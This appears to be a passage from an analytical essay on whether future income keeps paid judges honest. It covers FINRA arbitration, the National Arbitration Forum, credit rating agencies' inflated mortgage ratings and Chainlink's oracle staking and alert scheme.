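| Assign arbitrators without input from either side | +8 |
| Allow six strikes instead of four | −6 |
| Draw 15 names instead of ten | +3.7 |
| Draw 15 names and allow six strikes | −0.7 |
| Double arbitrators' fees | −6 |
| Cut arbitrators' fees by a quarter | +1 |

The result for doubling the fee is the opposite of what one would expect from the honesty condition. A better-paid FINRA arbitrator has more to lose, but loses it by ruling against a firm.

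These estimates compare awards with each arbitrator's own view of a fair award, which is inferred using the model. Nobody knows what the correct awards would have been. The finding about selection does not depend on the model, though. The model may also understate the problem for an untrusted judge. If arbitrators cared only about money, each would try to be slightly friendlier to the industry than the others, until all of them gave the lowest possible award. They would then agree perfectly, so agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are fair.

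### The National Arbitration Forum

Customers had even less influence at the National Arbitration Forum, a private company in Minnesota. In a 2009 complaint, the state's Attorney General, Lori Swanson, alleged that it had processed 214,000 consumer debt claims in 2006. Card companies and firms that bought unpaid debts brought the claims under clauses in customers' agreements that named the Forum as arbitrator. The complaint describes sales staff who earned commissions for persuading companies to add these clauses. One presentation to a lender said that the customer "really has little choice but to take care of this account".

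Swanson also alleged that the Forum had hidden financial ties to a debt collection business. A group of New York funds had invested $42 million in the Forum and, through another company, owned most of the business. The law firms behind that business had filed nearly 60% of the 2006 claims. The Forum denied the allegations, as the law firm Ballard Spahr noted in *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009).

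*Arbitration Abuse* (2009), a report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, gives better evidence on the rulings themselves. The staff read the files of 230 claims by a single debt buyer, which differed only in the debtor, the amount and the date of default. Two arbitrators dismissed all 58 of the claims they heard, and three others granted all 172 of theirs in full. The Forum's rules allowed arbitrators to dismiss 160 of the 230 claims because the debtor had received notice too late. These included 48 of the dismissed claims and 112 of the granted ones.

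A creditor could use a form letter to remove an arbitrator it disliked. After an arbitrator in Maine dismissed defective claims, the Forum introduced a rule that excluded him, supposedly because he was not a Maine lawyer, and he received no more cases there. All the files the staff examined dated from before the funds invested, so dependence on creditors for work may have been enough to produce this pattern without any shared ownership.

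The Forum defended itself by saying that creditors do just as well in court. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Minnesota AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Firm* (2009), it put lenders' success rate in debt cases at 93.8% in arbitration and over 96% in court. This is a fair reply to the argument that the win rate alone proves bias. But most debtors never respond to a claim in either place, so creditors win most cases by default, and the overall rates are weak evidence of how an arbitrator treats a defective claim. The House staff's comparison is better evidence, because the claims were nearly identical.

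Swanson sued on July 14, 2009. According to Alexander and Vest's *The Future of Mandatory Pre-Dispute Consumer Arbitration*, the case ended three days later. The Forum admitted no liability but agreed that within a week it would stop taking new consumer cases. It kept other work, including disputes over internet domain names.

Loss of business had not disciplined the Forum before then. By the complaint's account, industries new to the Forum were still bringing it claims despite sharp criticism from consumer groups and several exposés. Creditors had little reason to leave a tribunal that suited them, and their agreements bound their customers to it. The arbitrator in Maine did lose his cases there, after he applied the rules. The Forum lost its consumer business only when a state official intervened, and she did not have to prove any ruling wrong. Her claims were for consumer fraud, deceptive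 trade practices and false advertising, because the Forum had presented itself as neutral.

### Who should assign the cases

Competition for cases can also make judges better. Adam Smith believed that English courts living on fees had tried to attract business by being quicker and more impartial. *Rivalry and superior dispatch*, an article on medieval and early modern courts, takes up his argument and finds that competition and consent were widespread in some areas of law, though courts had a monopoly in others.

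Klerman's own history offers some support for Smith. Common Pleas used to release a debtor from an unwritten debt if he could find eleven people to swear that he was in the right. From the fifteenth century, King's Bench attracted these cases by letting a jury decide instead, which was surely also a better way to find out who owed what. But juries came to seem too ready to believe invented evidence against defendants, and in 1677 Parliament made most important kinds of unwritten contract unenforceable. In Germany, where courts still compete, *Forum Selling Abroad* credits the competition with improving the quality and speed of judging, but finds a more pervasive bias towards plaintiffs in cases against the press.

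Smith and a plaintiff can both observe speed. Someone who wants to win has less reason to seek impartiality, unless the other side also has to agree to the judge. Unions and employers are the usual example, since both go to arbitration repeatedly and know the arbitrators. Egan and colleagues cite research from the 1980s and 1990s, by Orley Ashenfelter, Henry Farber and others, which found such arbitrators to be "statistically exchangeable", meaning it made little difference which of them heard a case. Each side had rejected anyone known to favour the other.

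The brokerage model gives the same result if customers know as much as firms. The average award rises to about 60%, close to the 61% under random assignment, and awards vary much less from one arbitrator to another. Joint selection therefore has an advantage over a random draw when both sides are well informed. It still favours arbitrators near the middle of the range, whose awards need not be correct. An arbitrator who hopes that both sides will accept him again may prefer a compromise to a correct ruling that ruins one of them.

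Choosing a court when the contract is signed could also help, because the parties don't yet know which of them will sue, so both have reason to prefer a court that decides well. Klerman knows of no English contracts that named a court in advance, perhaps because the courts copied one another's rules and so differed little. The credit card agreements did name a tribunal in advance, but the card company wrote them and already knew it would bring nearly all the claims.

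Random assignment is safer when one party knows much more than the other, but it has a drawback that the brokerage estimates leave out. If every judge on the roster gets the same number of cases, judges can't gain work by pleasing a party, but they also can't lose work by selling a ruling unless somebody checks the rulings and strikes bad judges off the roster. Whoever does this controls the judges' future work, and has to want accuracy more than any particular result.

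The prospect of future work encourages any paid judge to be honest only if the people who assign the work want accurate rulings and can recognise them. A company that names an AI arbitrator in its terms of service may be able to recognise an accurate ruling but not want one. The same may be true of a bond issuer that pays for its own credit rating.

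## Credit rating agencies and their most profitable products

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA (the top grade) down. The borrower, called the issuer, pays for the grade, and a better grade lets it borrow more cheaply. When critics suspect the agencies of selling good grades, the agencies reply that lax grading would be too dangerous for them. If investors stopped believing the ratings, issuers would have no reason to buy them. *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* (Mariano, 2008) calls reputation the agencies' main asset and quotes a 1996 Economist article saying that they "must trade on their reputations".

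Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, beginning with John Moody's ratings of railroad bonds in 1909. According to *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), the agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, partly because photocopiers let investors read the rating books without paying. The fee for rating a new $200 million bond is roughly $80,000 to $100,000. An issuer pays one fee to learn the likely grade and a second to have the rating published, so the agency loses the second fee if the issuer dislikes the grade and walks away.

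Mortgage securities tested the agencies' defence. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and the highest last, so a bank could make AAA securities out of risky loans. About 60% of structured products like these had AAA ratings worldwide, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. The ratings depended on assumptions about how many loans would fail together. Fitch's model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and it broke down if they fell by 2%.

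When house prices fell, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products in November 2007 alone, 500 of them by more than ten notches, and more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities over the whole crisis. Downgrades on this scale show that the ratings were badly wrong, but not whether the agencies were careless, sincerely mistaken or deliberately generous. Investors also had difficulty telling these apart.

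### An agency that might be honest

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examine the agencies' defence with a model in which investors do not know an agency's type. The agency is either committed to the truth, and always reports what it finds, or opportunistic, and reports whatever earns it the most over time. Its reputation is the probability investors assign to its being committed, and it can charge more for a high rating when that probability is higher. It earns nothing from a low rating, because the issuer then abandons the project.

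Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps an opportunistic rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and when its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time.

The last result is surprising, since the agency with the best reputation has the most to lose. An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. An agency rates two securities, one after the other. Each costs $100 to fund and is equally likely to be good and repay $200 or bad and repay nothing, so without a rating it is worth $100. The agency's fee is the value a top rating adds, which would be $100 if investors fully trusted the rating. The agency values a fee on the second security at 0.8 times the same fee on the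 first.

On the second security an opportunistic agency has no future left to protect, so it gives a top rating regardless. Investors foresee this and pay according to how likely they think it is that the agency is committed. Now suppose that the first security is bad. If the agency gives it a top rating, it collects a fee today, but the security fails. A committed agency would never have made that mistake, so investors conclude that this one is opportunistic and pay nothing for its second rating. If it refuses, it earns nothing today, but investors think better of it, because an opportunistic agency would have been less likely to refuse. (A top rating on a security that repays leaves its reputation unchanged, since either kind of agency would have given it.)

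At a reputation of 90%, a top rating is worth $82 even to investors who expect an opportunistic agency to pass every bad security. Refusing to pass one would make investors certain that the agency is honest and earn it a $100 fee on the second security, but that fee is worth only $80 today, so the agency inflates the rating and takes the $82. At a reputation of 50%, the same rating would bring in only $33, which is less than the $80 from refusing. Always inflating would then be a mistake, so the agency refuses often enough to keep its ratings worth buying.

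| Agency's reputation | Share of bad securities an opportunistic agency passes | Fee for a top rating | Chance that a top-rated security is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | $49 | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | $68 | 84% |
| 85% | 88% | $77 | 88% |
| 90% | 100% | $82 | 91% |

An agency with a better reputation can charge more for a false rating today, and one that investors already trust has little trust left to gain by refusing. Investors put up with this because a high-reputation agency's ratings are worth more on average, as the last column shows. Such an agency is probably committed, even though opportunistic agencies are least honest at that level of reputation. Opportunistic agencies don't keep getting more honest as reputation falls, however. At a reputation of 10%, they pass 79% of bad securities because they have so little to protect.

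Suppose the agency also rates ordinary corporate bonds. This business is worth $100 to it today and would end if investors caught it inflating ratings. The agency then refuses every bad security, whatever the agency's reputation, because no single fee exceeds $100. A longer future in complex products would also help keep the agency honest, but the example stops after two securities.

Mathis and colleagues find that the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote, other things being equal. This fits their prediction, since the agencies were earning more and more from these products. Jeon and Lovo put the growth of the three agencies' rating revenue at 17% a year from 1998 to 2005, when it reached $4.9 billion. But the AAA share could also have risen because the agencies had sincerely come to believe that house prices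 could not fall.

### Building and spending a reputation

Investors would not normally catch an agency as surely as they do in the example, because honestly rated securities sometimes default too. Suppose that 2% of an honest agency's top-rated securities default, compared with 20% of a lax agency's. After one default, investors who were 95% sure that an agency was honest would still be about 66% sure, while investors who were 50% sure would be only about 9% sure. A trusted agency can therefore sell some false ratings, become strict when its reputation falls, and start selling them again once trust returns.

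Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Fulghieri and colleagues with the same sequence, in which a monopoly agency first builds a reputation for truthful ratings and then sells high ratings to any issuer willing to pay. They also cite a case that resembles the first phase. When Standard & Poor's began rating insurers, which only A. M. Best had rated until then, it applied stricter standards than Best did. Standard & Poor's had reason to be strict because it still had to build a reputation in that market.

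However, an agency that has lost business may try to win it back by being lenient rather than strict. After a procedural mistake, Standard & Poor's was shut out of a large part of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, compared its later ratings with those other agencies gave the same securities, and found that it had eased its standards. Over the same period, it recovered some of the lost deals. Issuers choose the agency, and they were apparently more willing to overlook its mistake than they would have been to overlook strict ratings.

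A rating agency may be more willing to sacrifice its reputation for immediate profit during an economic boom. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) model an agency whose fees, labour costs and chances of exposure vary over time, and find that its ratings are less accurate in booms. Fees are higher then, so a false rating earns more. Competing employers make good analysts harder to keep, so accurate ratings cost more to produce. Few securities default, so mistakes are less likely to be exposed. Under the honesty condition, if a boom doubles the gain from a false rating and halves the chance of discovery, the agency needs four times the stake in future work to stay honest.

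The agency's stake depends on how long people expect the boom to last. If good times persist, high fees today suggest high fees later, so the agency has more to protect. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro find that their result can weaken when conditions persist and strengthens when they tend to return to normal. Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel had the same difficulty during a boom that its members expected to end. Competition between agencies does not change these findings much.

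Concern for reputation can also distort ratings even when nobody has offered the agency anything. In Mariano's model, issuers pay in advance and can't afford bribes, but an agency may be unsure of its analysis and want to look competent. A project with a bad rating gets no funding, so nobody learns whether the rating was wrong. A monopoly agency can therefore give bad ratings to projects it has good reason to think are sound, just to avoid a visible error. When two agencies compete, a bad rating doesn't demonstrate competence, so they are tempted to take a chance on a good one. Judges whose errors are visible for only one kind of verdict might be biased in the same way, and higher pay would not necessarily correct it.

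### A second reputation among issuers

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, models a rating agency that wants investors to think it credible and issuers to think it lenient. It can achieve both because issuers know more than investors. An issuer usually knows the weaknesses of its own security, so it can learn from a high grade how lenient the agency is. Investors see only the grade and perhaps, years later, a default that might have been bad luck.

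A rating agency benefits from showing issuers that it is lenient only if those issuers will bring it more business. A company may sell only one bond every few years, but the market for packaged mortgages is dominated by a few banks that may each return every month. Frenkel finds that agencies may inflate ratings in markets with few issuers, and offers this as an explanation of why inflation appeared in particular in the markets for mortgage securities and the products built from them. Frequent issuers have an advantage similar to the one brokerage firms have over their customers when the firms know which arbitrators to strike from a list.

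In laboratory experiments, Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation*, found that people exchanged favours even when it cost them money. One participant played an issuer, who could pay in advance for a rating, and another played the agency, which lost money if it published an untruthful one. A purely self-interested agency would always tell the truth in this game, and an issuer who foresaw that would never ask for a rating. Issuers often asked anyway, and agencies often repaid them with false good ratings. The players had no long careers at stake, so this is weak evidence about firms, but it suggests that a fine may not be enough to stop parties who deal with each other repeatedly from exchanging favours.

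### Cole and Cooley's defence of the agencies

Cole and Cooley think that reputation generally keeps rating agencies honest. In *Rating Agencies*, they call much of the regulatory worry about issuers paying for ratings "a distraction". In a later version of the argument, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023), they accept that issuers can distort the information investors receive by hiding ratings they dislike, but they still put more of the blame on regulation. The later version also discloses that Cooley once sat on the board of managers of Standard & Poor's Financial Services.

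Their agency is tempted to save money by skipping the analysis and handing out grades at random. Let c be the fee for a rating, e the cost of doing it properly and β the agency's discount factor. An honest agency earns c − e per rating in every period. One that shirks earns c once and then loses all its customers. It stays honest if

(c − e)/(1 − β) > c

which is the same as e < βc. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agency needs to keep only a little over 5% of the fee as profit.

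The requirement is this mild because the model assumes that everybody learns the true quality of every security at the end of each period. An agency that rates ten securities at random, with four possible grades, has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. The assumption is reasonable for a large portfolio of short-lived bonds, but not for a new kind of mortgage security, because the loans may perform well for years while house prices rise. If the chance of discovery were 10% per period, the same agency would have to keep about 34% of its fee as profit.

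Elamin argues in *Believe Only What You See* that agencies did well with bonds and badly with structured products only because investors could check the outcomes of bonds but not those of structured products. In Elamin's model, if nobody can verify ratings, the agency doesn't reveal what it knows in any equilibrium. If others can verify them with some probability, however small, a sufficiently patient agency can be fully truthful.

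The two models also differ in their assumptions about fees. Cole and Cooley's agency collects the same fee, c, whatever rating it gives, while the agency in Mathis and colleagues' model earns nothing from a low rating. Real agencies fall between the two because they charge one fee in any case and a second only if the issuer goes ahead. Jeon and Lovo note that an agency inflates its ratings when the gap between the fees for high and low ratings is large enough.

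Even Cole and Cooley's agency may distort its ratings if its customers want it to. American regulators have used ratings since the 1930s to decide which securities banks may hold, and they later extended the practice to pension and money market funds. Some of these institutions would like to take more risk than the rules allow, because deposit insurance or a pension guarantee will cover part of the losses. An inflated AAA rating lets them take that risk. In the model, everybody knows which ratings the agency inflates, and the restricted investors buy the securities because the ratings are inflated. Cole and Cooley don't expect a return to investor payment to solve the problem, because these investors would want the same ratings if they paid for them.

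This is a good argument against blaming issuer payment alone, but it does little to show that reputation keeps ratings accurate. Investors who knowingly buy a flattering grade have no reason to punish the agency for it. Trusting investors can lead to a similar result. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) finds more inflation when more investors take ratings at face value. In both cases, the agency's future income depends on people who don't insist on accuracy.

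Who pays for a rating can also affect what it measures, even when nobody lies. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) presents a model in which investors pay for ratings that are as informative as possible about a firm's underlying value, because they want to trade on them. Firms pay for ratings that also reflect how hard their managers work, which strengthens the managers' incentives through the share price.

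Cole and Cooley concede that, on mortgage ratings, the agencies seem to have lost their reputation only for the securities they got wrong, and the market for those was already shrinking fast. They write that the trade-off was "tilted sharply in favor of deviating". Meanwhile, the agencies kept rating a vast number of ordinary bonds. The SEC, the American securities regulator, approved seven new agencies between 2003 and 2008, but Jeon and Lovo report that this had little effect on a market in which Moody's and Standard & Poor's each had about 40% and Fitch about 15%.

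This weakens the more reassuring part of Mathis and colleagues' findings. Income from ordinary bonds restrains an agency only if laxity on mortgages would cost it that income, and it seems the agencies had little reason to fear that. In the example, the $100 of other business protects investors because the agency would lose it if caught inflating ratings. If customers judge the two kinds of rating separately, the agency can inflate one kind however much it earns from the other. An AI judge with thousands of routine disputes and a few very lucrative ones would be in the same position if its routine customers didn't care how it had ruled in the lucrative ones.

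### Letting a platform choose the rater

Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform stands between the issuer and the agency so that the agency no longer depends on the issuer for its fee. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to create a related system for assigning agencies to structured products. Unless it found a better system, the SEC was to adopt one in which a board picked the agency for the first rating and the issuer still paid.

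If a board assigned agencies to deals, an agency could not win a deal by promising leniency, and smaller agencies could get a chance to prove themselves. Jeon and Lovo point out that an issuer could still shop around for additional ratings. The SEC studied the options in a 2012 report. Issuers continued to pay for ratings after the reform. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, two SEC advisory committees were examining this arrangement shortly before the 2020 pandemic and asking whether it encourages agencies to inflate first ratings or delay downgrades.

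Macroresilience's *Ratings Reform* (2010) raises a harder objection to a central platform. If every agency on it applies standards strict enough to make a deal unprofitable, the issuer drops the deal and no agency earns a fee. The agencies would therefore share an interest in loose standards even if they never competed for customers. *Ratings Reform* argues that their profits had grown over the previous two decades mainly because they kept agreeing to rate new kinds of product generously, moving from ordinary bonds to tranches of loans and eventually to trading strategies.

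Paying the agency in full whether or not the deal goes ahead would remove its gain from passing any one bad security. But if strict ratings would end the market for the whole product, the agencies would still lose all later fees for rating it. The platform would have to make up for that loss, for example by giving agencies with accurate records more work on other products, and it would need a way to measure accuracy before the defaults occur.

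## Chainlink's use of future fees as security

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically. It cannot access anything outside the blockchain, so a contract that lends dollars against ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, needs somebody to report what ether is worth. An oracle is a service that makes such reports. It counts as a judge here because its report determines who gets paid. If an oracle reports ten times the true price, a borrower can pledge ether worth $1 million, borrow $8 million and never repay it.

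Chainlink is one of the most widely used oracles. Each price it publishes comes from a group of operators who run computers called nodes. Every operator collects the price from several exchanges and data vendors, drops obvious errors and signs its own figure. The nodes then combine these figures, for example by taking the median, and publish a single price that any contract can read. To set the median, an attacker has to control or bribe the operators of more than half of the nodes.

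Applications pay for the reports, and operators receive their share in LINK, Chainlink's token. According to Galaxy, a digital-asset company that has since launched a fund using Chainlink's services, the Chainlink Foundation's staff approve the operators for services that Chainlink manages. Applications with their own networks choose their own operators. So for its main services, Chainlink has something like the platform that Mathis and colleagues proposed for credit ratings.

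A false price is also much easier to detect than an inflated credit rating, because anyone can compare it with prices on public exchanges within minutes. The probability of detecting a badly false price should therefore be close to 1. The money may be gone by the time the false price is detected, so the operators' honesty depends on what they would lose afterwards.

### Counting future fees as a deposit

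*Chainlink 2.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by employees and advisers of the company behind the service, uses the term "future fee opportunity" for the fees, net of expenses, that an operator can expect to earn if it behaves and would lose if it didn't. The paper's simplest measure assumes that the operator will keep earning its average net revenue, and discounts that future income to its value today. The paper treats the result as part of the operator's deposit. A new operator can make up for having no record by depositing more tokens, while an established one can rely more on its future fees.

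To help users estimate these amounts, they planned an "implicit-incentive framework", a collection of data and methods that each user could weigh differently. They sum up an operator's total stake as

$S ≈ $D + $F + $FS + $R

$D is everything the operator has deposited across all the networks it serves. $F is the present value of its future fees across all networks. $FS is the present value of fees it hopes to earn from services that don't exist yet, and $R is the value of its reputation outside Chainlink. Breidenbach and colleagues describe the sum as rough and largely conceptual.

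Chainlink's measure closely resembles the bond plus the stake in future work in the honesty condition, but it leaves out the detection probability and what the operator could earn after losing its position. A company that can move its staff and servers to another blockchain business loses less than $F.

Users can check $D because the deposits are on a public ledger. But an operator forfeits a deposit only for faults that the rules cover, and reporting a false price on one network might not affect the operator's deposits on others.

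$F is harder to check. The blockchain records many payments to operators, but not what they spend on staff and data licences or how much they value future income. Some of the income may not come from users. Chainlink's *Understanding the Security Impact Curve and Future Fee Opportunity*, based on a talk published in January 2022, describes some networks as profitable on application fees alone, which suggests that others still needed a subsidy. It explains how a good record and a large deposit should attract fees, but gives no example of an operator that lost fees after a fault. Galaxy calls reputational penalties "soft" on their own, and notes that before Chainlink introduced deposits, dissatisfied buyers could do little except replace the operators.

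Part of $F depends on public confidence in the whole network, which makes it a weak deterrent for any single operator. If an operator on a feed with 31 nodes learns that 16 others have already taken bribes, the false price will go out and users will leave whatever it does. Its only remaining reason to refuse a bribe is the fees it could keep by staying honest. Breidenbach and colleagues compare future fees to Bitcoin miners' investment in equipment, which would lose value if the miners attacked Bitcoin, but that comparison works best for miners acting as a group.

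They suggest estimating $FS from Chainlink's past growth but admit that it is hard to measure objectively. It depends on how optimistic the operator is, which nobody else can observe. That optimism would also fade if Chainlink began losing customers, so operators would have less to lose just as the network was in trouble.

$R may be the largest term for some operators. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, and the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken had both joined by 2021, and a proven fraud could cost either of them far more than its oracle fees. Nobody can reliably estimate that loss, and an operator known only by a pseudonym may have no outside reputation to lose. Breidenbach and colleagues also suggest including outside business in estimates of future fees, so an analyst could mistakenly count it in both $F and $R.

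### One stake behind many contracts

Even if the figure for $S$ is correct, developers can misjudge their risk by comparing it only with what an attacker could take from their own contract. Suppose each of the 31 operators on a feed has $1 million to lose and cheating is always detected. An attacker needs 16 operators, which costs a little over $16 million. Twenty lending contracts read the price, and a false price would let the attacker take $5 million from each. Each developer compares $5 million with $16 million and concludes that the contract is safe. But the same false price reaches all twenty contracts, so the attacker collects $100 million for a little over $16 million.

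The operators' stake is enough to protect three of these contracts. To protect all twenty, each operator would need a stake of at least $6.25 million. Each developer has counted the same $16 million as security for their own contract, and they couldn't detect this error from the calculation alone.

The same mistake is possible across feeds. Operators can lose their future fees from the whole network only once, so if they also report the price of bitcoin and expect to lose all those fees over a false ether price, they lose no more by falsifying both at once. A separate deposit for the bitcoin feed, by contrast, would add to the cost of the attack.

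Blockchain researchers call a system secure when corrupting it costs much more than it earns. *Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2024) applies this test to EigenLayer, which lets people who have put down a deposit to help secure Ethereum pledge the same deposit to other services. Anyone who provably cheats one service risks losing the deposit and being banned from all of them. This is a severe penalty for cheating one service, but cheating ten doesn't make it ten times larger.

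For a single network, Breidenbach and colleagues rightly tell users to consider the total profit an attacker could make from all the contracts that rely on it. They point out that this is usually much less than the contracts hold. For example, an attacker might be able to extract only $100 million from a $1 billion contract. But a developer would have to estimate the possible theft from everyone else's contracts too, and that estimate changes whenever a new contract starts reading the price.

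In their argument for growth, Breidenbach and colleagues give too little weight to the fact that new users also bring more money to steal. They expect new users to bring in fees, fees to attract more nodes, and the larger network to protect everyone at a lower cost per user. But growth makes the network safer only if the cost of an attack rises faster than the possible profit, and they rely on a separate scheme to ensure that.

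### Paying a single watchdog

In the separate scheme, operators deposit tokens, which they can lose (be "slashed") if another operator exposes a false report. After the nodes report, each gets a chance, in random order, to raise an alert. An alert sends the question to a slower and more expensive group of nodes, which acts as an appeal panel. If the panel finds that the majority reported falsely, the first operator to have raised the alert receives the deposits of all the operators that reported falsely. An operator that raises a false alarm loses a deposit of its own.

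If 100 nodes each deposit $20,000, the deposits total $2 million. A false majority has at least 51 members, so the watchdog would collect just over $1 million. The briber has to offer every operator more than that, because if one stays silent, the next in line can still claim the reward. Bribing all 100 therefore costs more than $100 million. If the operators who raised the alert shared the reward instead, each could expect only about $20,000, and the briber would need about $2 million.

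The required bribe grows with the square of the number of nodes, since extra nodes increase both the reward and the number of people who might claim it. With 300 nodes and the same deposits, the bribe is about $900 million. Breidenbach and Juels (2026), in *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, show that no scheme with a fixed budget and fixed penalties can exceed this rate of growth. They also describe a version in which all nodes decide at the same time whether to raise an alert. One danger is that a node could prove its choice to the briber early, which would help the briber pay only for silence.

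The $100 million figure also assumes that the operators act independently. If ten companies ran ten nodes each, no company could gain much more than $1 million by raising an alert, and a briber could silence all ten for about $10 million. Contracts that act on a price immediately could lose their money before the panel rules. The forfeited deposits go to the watchdog, not to the victims, and Breidenbach and colleagues suggest insurance for those losses. In 2021 they were still working on a formal proof of the scheme's security.

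Future fees can't have the same effect, although the white paper treats them as if they could. In one example, three nodes have $10,000 each in future fees and no deposits, and its formula gives the network $90,000 of security. But nobody can confiscate a dismissed operator's future fees and pay them to a watchdog in a lump sum. Some of the work might pass to honest operators later, if users stayed. Without a reward for the watchdog, an attacker could buy two of the three nodes for a little over $20,000.

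### The appeal panel's own stake

The scheme depends on the appeal panel, which Breidenbach and colleagues assume to be an "incorruptible, maximally reliable source of truth". They suggest forming the panel from the network's most reliable and longest-serving nodes, partly because these have so much future fee income to protect. The deposit scheme therefore still relies on future fees. One panel may serve several networks at once.

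If the panel had 21 members with $1 million each in future fees, an attacker could buy a majority for a little over $11 million. The panel would then declare the false price correct, and any watchdog that objected would lose its deposit. The attacker would still have to pay the reporting nodes something, but those nodes would no longer expect $1 million for raising an alert.

Breidenbach and colleagues offer a partial answer with two tools, DECO and Town Crier, which let a node prove what a data source's website showed. If outsiders could check the same proof, they could more easily expose a corrupt panel. But the bribe would be unattractive only if the panel's members stood to lose enough from exposure.

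Dekker, Ersoy and Erkin analysed this dependence in *Mitigating game theoretic vulnerabilities in Chainlink*, a 2021 student research paper from Delft University of Technology. They examined when honesty is a strictly dominant strategy, meaning that an operator earns more by being honest whatever the others do. If the panel is perfectly reliable, an ordinary operator reports honestly unless its gain from corruption exceeds the forfeited deposits it could win, about $1 million in the example with 100 nodes. If the panel is completely dishonest, an operator earns more by lying unless the fee for an honest report is implausibly large.

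A panel member, in turn, has a dominant reason to be honest only if

future fees + change in future fees > gain from the false price + bribes + gain from betting against LINK

Users can't check this inequality because they don't know how much the panel members value their future fees. They can't even tell whether an honest member would gain work by taking it over from the cheats or lose work because customers abandon Chainlink altogether. Dekker and colleagues conclude that users can't tell whether honesty is the dominant strategy for the panel, and so can't tell whether it is for the ordinary operators either.

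This is a convincing objection to the white paper's claim that users could judge the network's security with strong confidence, but it doesn't show that the panel would cheat. The analysis favors Chainlink by assuming that members of a corrupt majority lose all their future fees, when a panel whose ruling nobody could disprove might keep them. But Dekker and colleagues also leave out legal penalties, which could matter a great deal to a company like T-Systems.

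Dekker and colleagues propose making panel members lock up LINK tokens, which would lose value if the market learned of a fraud. Since members could protect themselves by betting on a fall in the price, they add the threat that LINK holders could respond to a fraud by moving to a copy of the network in which the cheats' tokens no longer exist. *STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on blockchains that rely on deposits, gives another reason to prefer confiscation to a fall in price. With confiscation, a validator who accepts a bribe loses its deposit even if the attack fails.

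If operators' locked tokens could be confiscated, users could compare the value of those tokens with the possible profit from a fraud. But a majority of LINK holders would have to recognise the fraud and agree on who was guilty, much as token holders now settle disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Dekker and colleagues also doubt that operators could lock up enough tokens when billions of dollars are at risk.

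### What Chainlink had built by 2026

Chainlink began taking deposits in December 2022. Operators could first lose part of their deposits under the second version, v0.2, which went live on November 28, 2023 (Chainlink, 2023). The table uses the amounts in Chainlink's launch details and a count of 31 operators from Figment, a staking company. The dollar values use a LINK price of $12.35, which Galaxy used in late 2025.

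| Staking v0.2 | LINK | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on all deposits | 45,000,000 | $556 million |
| Limit on operators' deposits | 4,125,000 | $51 million |
| Largest deposit by one operator | 75,000 | $926,000 |
| Loss per operator after a valid alert | 700 | $8,600 |
| Combined loss of 31 operators | 21,700 | $268,000 |
| Reward for the alert | 7,000 | $86,000 |

Over 90% of Chainlink's staking pool is reserved for members of the public, whose deposits can't be slashed. An operator with the largest permitted deposit loses less than 1% of it when slashed. That loss, $8,600, is small for a company whose report can move millions of dollars, though Galaxy argues that slashing turns reliability into "enforceable economics".

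More importantly, the penalty doesn't apply to false prices published on time. Under the rules on Chainlink's staking page, an alert is valid if the price of ether in dollars on Ethereum has gone more than three hours without an update. Operators have the first 20 minutes to raise it, and then any member of the public with a deposit can. A briber would struggle to silence that many people. No appeal panel is needed, because the blockchain records when the last update arrived. Chainlink penalises only a fault that a program can verify, which avoids the problem that Dekker and colleagues identified.

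The page lists only one feed as covered, while Galaxy counts roughly 2,000 price feeds across at least 27 blockchains. Users still depend on future fees and reputation for protection on the other feeds, and for protection against false prices on the covered one.

The amount of money that relies on Chainlink is uncertain. Chainlink (2026) put the total value it secures at $110 billion in July. Batycka (2026), in *Chainlink’s CCIP stack drives $110b in value secured, overtaking DeFi oracles*, splits this into $60 billion of tokens that use Chainlink's service for moving assets between blockchains and $50 billion that relies on its data feeds. The *Chainlink (LINK)* page of DefiLlama, an independent tracker, showed $26 billion in mid-2026. The counting methods evidently differ, since Chainlink's figure for data feeds alone is almost twice DefiLlama's.

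Neither figure measures how much an attacker could steal. Polymarket, for example, uses Chainlink's reports to settle short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, so an operator could bet on its own report. Those bets had attracted more than $7 billion in trading by July 2026.

Galaxy's data allow a rough estimate of the value of operators' future fees. Operators had earned about $399 million from price feeds, 97% of all recorded rewards. If that total goes back to the launch in May 2019, it averages about $61 million a year. If that income continued forever, it would be worth about $610 million today to all operators combined, before expenses and at a discount rate of 10% a year. An attacker who could extract 10% of the $26 billion, the share in the white paper's example, would gain $2.6 billion.

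These numbers don't mean that an attack is about to become profitable, because nobody could easily falsify every feed at once. A single feed has less to steal, but its operators also earn only part of the $61 million. Newer income has added little. By July 2026, Chainlink's network had received about $8 million in total from a scheme that shares the profits when lending contracts sell off borrowers' collateral.

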